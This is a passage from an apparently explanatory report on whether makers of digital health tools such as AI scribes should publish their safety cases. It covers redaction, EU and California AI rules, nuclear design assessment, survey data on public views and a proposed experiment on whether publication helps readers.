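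Security is a better reason to withhold details. If a hazard log explains how an intruder could alter patients' records through a fault that nobody has fixed, publishing it would help the intruder. Software companies commonly keep such details private until they have released a fix. A maker could do the same and record in the public version that it has withheld one security hazard.

The European rules on major chemical hazards, named after the Seveso accident, show how a law can inform the public while protecting sensitive information. Under the current directive, from 2012, members of the public can ask to see the safety report for any of the more dangerous sites. If confidentiality or public security prevents its release, the authorities must provide an amended version, such as a non-technical summary, that still covers the general nature of the major hazards and how an accident could affect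 people and the environment.

France tightened access to information about industrial sites after attacks on two of them in 2015. Its 2017 instructions created an intermediate category of information that people with a legitimate interest, such as neighbours of a site, could consult under supervision but not take away. Under a similar arrangement for hospitals, a patients' group could visit the trust's offices with a technical adviser to read the full safety case for a record system, while the public version omitted details an attacker could use.

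The newer rules for AI developers also rely on redacted or summarised documents:

| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Law |
| Covers | The most capable models, for risks on a very large scale | The most capable models, for risks such as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people |
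| What the public gets | Summaries of the developer's framework and of its report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | The framework itself, and summaries of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk |
| What the developer can remove | Material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Material that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

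SB 53 also requires the developer to describe what it has removed and justify the removal, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then check after an accident whether the developer had hidden a relevant warning.

The EU code calls for something close to a safety case. The full report on a model must justify accepting the model's risks and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public summary only has to give a high-level account of the risks and safeguards. Outsiders may therefore never see the conditions they would need to tell when the justification no longer holds.

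Neither set of rules would require the maker of an AI scribe to publish anything about allergies missing from its notes, because harm to one patient at a time is far too small to qualify.

Stated redactions work well when the missing material is a detail, but not when it is the only evidence for the claim most in doubt. If the scribe's maker withheld its test of omitted allergies, readers could not judge the figure of 600 a year or anything calculated from it. A redaction notice should therefore identify the claim that depends on the missing material and name any independent person who has checked that material.

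### Who would read them

Some safety cases run to hundreds of pages, and few patients will read even 20. This matters less if the right specialists do. Let q be the chance that one reader notices a particular flaw, and let k be the number of readers. If they read independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each reader independently has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, three readers have a 14% chance of finding it between them, and 50 readers have a 92% chance. But readers with the same background tend to miss the same things. Fifty software engineers could overlook a dangerous assumption about penicillin that one pharmacist would question.

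If 100 trusts use a product, 100 safety officers are already supposed to examine the maker's report. Publication would add little to their work if they asked their questions on a public page, where all of them could see the answers. Relying on them seems more promising than waiting for volunteers.

The British nuclear industry has invited public comment more openly. Regulators normally assess a new type of reactor before anyone applies the design to a particular site, in a process called generic design assessment. The company publishes much of its safety submission on a website, leaving out commercially confidential and security-sensitive parts, and has to answer comments from the public. The regulators see the comments and answers, and publish their own assessments.

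That process gives a member of the public a written answer from the company, which most NHS patients could not get about a digital tool. The number of comments would be a poor measure of the process's value, because one comment about a cooling pump that led the regulators to demand a change would do more for the safety argument than a hundred about the cost of nuclear power. The regulators' specialists study the submission in detail whether or not anybody comments, so the scheme does not rely on volunteers to find flaws, whereas the NHS has no specialists doing this for most digital tools.

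Plain-language summaries can reach people who will never read the full safety case, but whoever writes them decides what to leave out. The summary of the growth charts' safety record omitted the problem with term babies. One safeguard would be to require every summary to include the weakest assumption and the unresolved hazards, with links to the relevant pages of the full safety case.

### Reassurance without good reason

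A published safety case can reassure people even if it is unsound. The Nimrod safety case would have looked impressive on a public website, and few visitors would have noticed that it missed the danger of fire. People may assume that somebody else has checked a public document, and so not check it themselves.

Suppose makers publish 100 safety cases, of which 20 are unsound. If outsiders examine one in ten and find the problem in half of the unsound ones they read, they will expose about one unsound case. The other 19 will look as open as the 80 sound ones. Exposing that one case would be a benefit, but with so little scrutiny, the fact that the rest were published would be a poor reason to trust them.

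A database could reduce this danger by showing who outside the company had examined each report, what they objected to and how the maker responded. A report that nobody outside the company has examined should be labelled "no independent review" at the top. This would also give makers a reason to seek out critics, since they would otherwise have to explain the label to hospital buyers.

### What patients say they want to know

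MHRA (2026) summarises 761 responses to the National Commission's call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Among patients and members of the public, 83% disagreed that the current rules on AI in health care are sufficient for transparency. So did 66% of health professionals, 64% of care providers and 54% of industry respondents.

Many respondents shared this complaint, but these figures do not measure opinion in the whole population, because people with strong views are more likely to respond. Public respondents were also dissatisfied with more than transparency, since 81% thought the rules insufficient on safety and performance, and 82% on data. Respondents could have had many things other than safety cases in mind.

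In the written comments, patients and the public wanted to know where AI was involved in their care, and wanted clearer communication when things went wrong. One public body asked developers to publish plain English statements of a product's intended use, data sources, performance and limitations. An academic researcher wanted vendors to provide the information needed to compare risks and benefits properly. A short statement might satisfy the public body, but the researcher would probably need the full safety case.

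Clark and her co-authors' roundtable in April 2026 addressed the same question. Its 50 participants came from policy, research, the NHS, industry and voluntary organisations, so they were not a sample of patients. One participant wanted enough information to avoid filling the gaps with fear or the week's worst headline, and said "it's not a technical education I'm looking for". The group's suggestions included stories from patients' point of view that covered risks as well as benefits, and clear guidance on what happens when something goes wrong.

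The participants also discussed a March 2026 poll of 2,093 UK adults. When asked for their main feeling about the NHS using AI for clinical tasks such as diagnosis, 39% chose anxiety about whether it was safe and accurate (46% of women and 31% of men). Another 24% were concerned that care would feel less human, and 28% chose one of the two positive answers.

Longer discussions produced similar priorities. The Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. MHRA reports that participants' top priority was accuracy and that they considered human oversight essential. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) also found that support for AI depended on strong safeguards. For scribes, Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*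 (2026) concludes that public support requires trust, confidence and transparency.

Few of these people are asking for a hazard log, but a safety case contains the answers to many of their questions. A practice could turn the safety case for its scribe into a short notice explaining that software drafts the notes, that it leaves out about 3 in every 100 new drug allergies, that the doctor is supposed to catch these omissions, and that nobody has yet measured how often doctors do. Without that last fact, the notice would be another general assurance. It would also suggest that patients who mention a new allergy ask to see it in their record before they leave. This would cover accuracy and human oversight, and give patients something useful to do.

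### Question 37

In question 37 of its 2026 consultation on the two safety standards, NHS England asked to what extent, "if at all", the NHS should inform or engage patients and the public in how the standards keep digital health technologies safe, and how to do this effectively. The question was open-ended and did not mention publishing safety cases, so a supporter of publication had to raise the idea.

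Patients probably supplied few of the answers. NHS England described the exercise as primarily technical and aimed it at people with experience or knowledge of the standards. The list of roles included "patient or service user representative", but an ordinary patient would have had to choose "other".

Question 37 was in the optional section, so anyone who wanted publication to become a duty would have done better to propose it under question 19, which was in the section on the standards themselves and asked for missing requirements and suggested wording. Question 35, on applying the standards where several organisations use similar technology, was the natural place to propose a shared database, but it was also in the optional section.

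### Testing whether publication helps

The call for evidence and the roundtable covered AI and its regulation in general, and neither tested how people respond to a safety case. Clark and her co-authors recommend research into which messages work for different communities, and warn against assuming that a particular kind of information will build trust.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write two safety cases for an AI scribe, one sound and one with a serious flaw, such as a missing check on referral letters. They would give some volunteers the full document, some a plain summary and some a one-line assurance, then ask each volunteer whether they would accept the scribe at their own practice. The one-line assurance would be the same for both scribes, so it could not help volunteers tell them apart.

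If publication helps, people who read the full document or the summary should accept the sound scribe more often than the flawed one. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% acceptance would take about 385 readers of each version, by the formula for comparing two tools. If acceptance rose equally for both scribes, publication would build trust without improving anyone's judgement. Researchers could repeat the test with pharmacists and safety officers, who may spot a flaw that most patients would miss.
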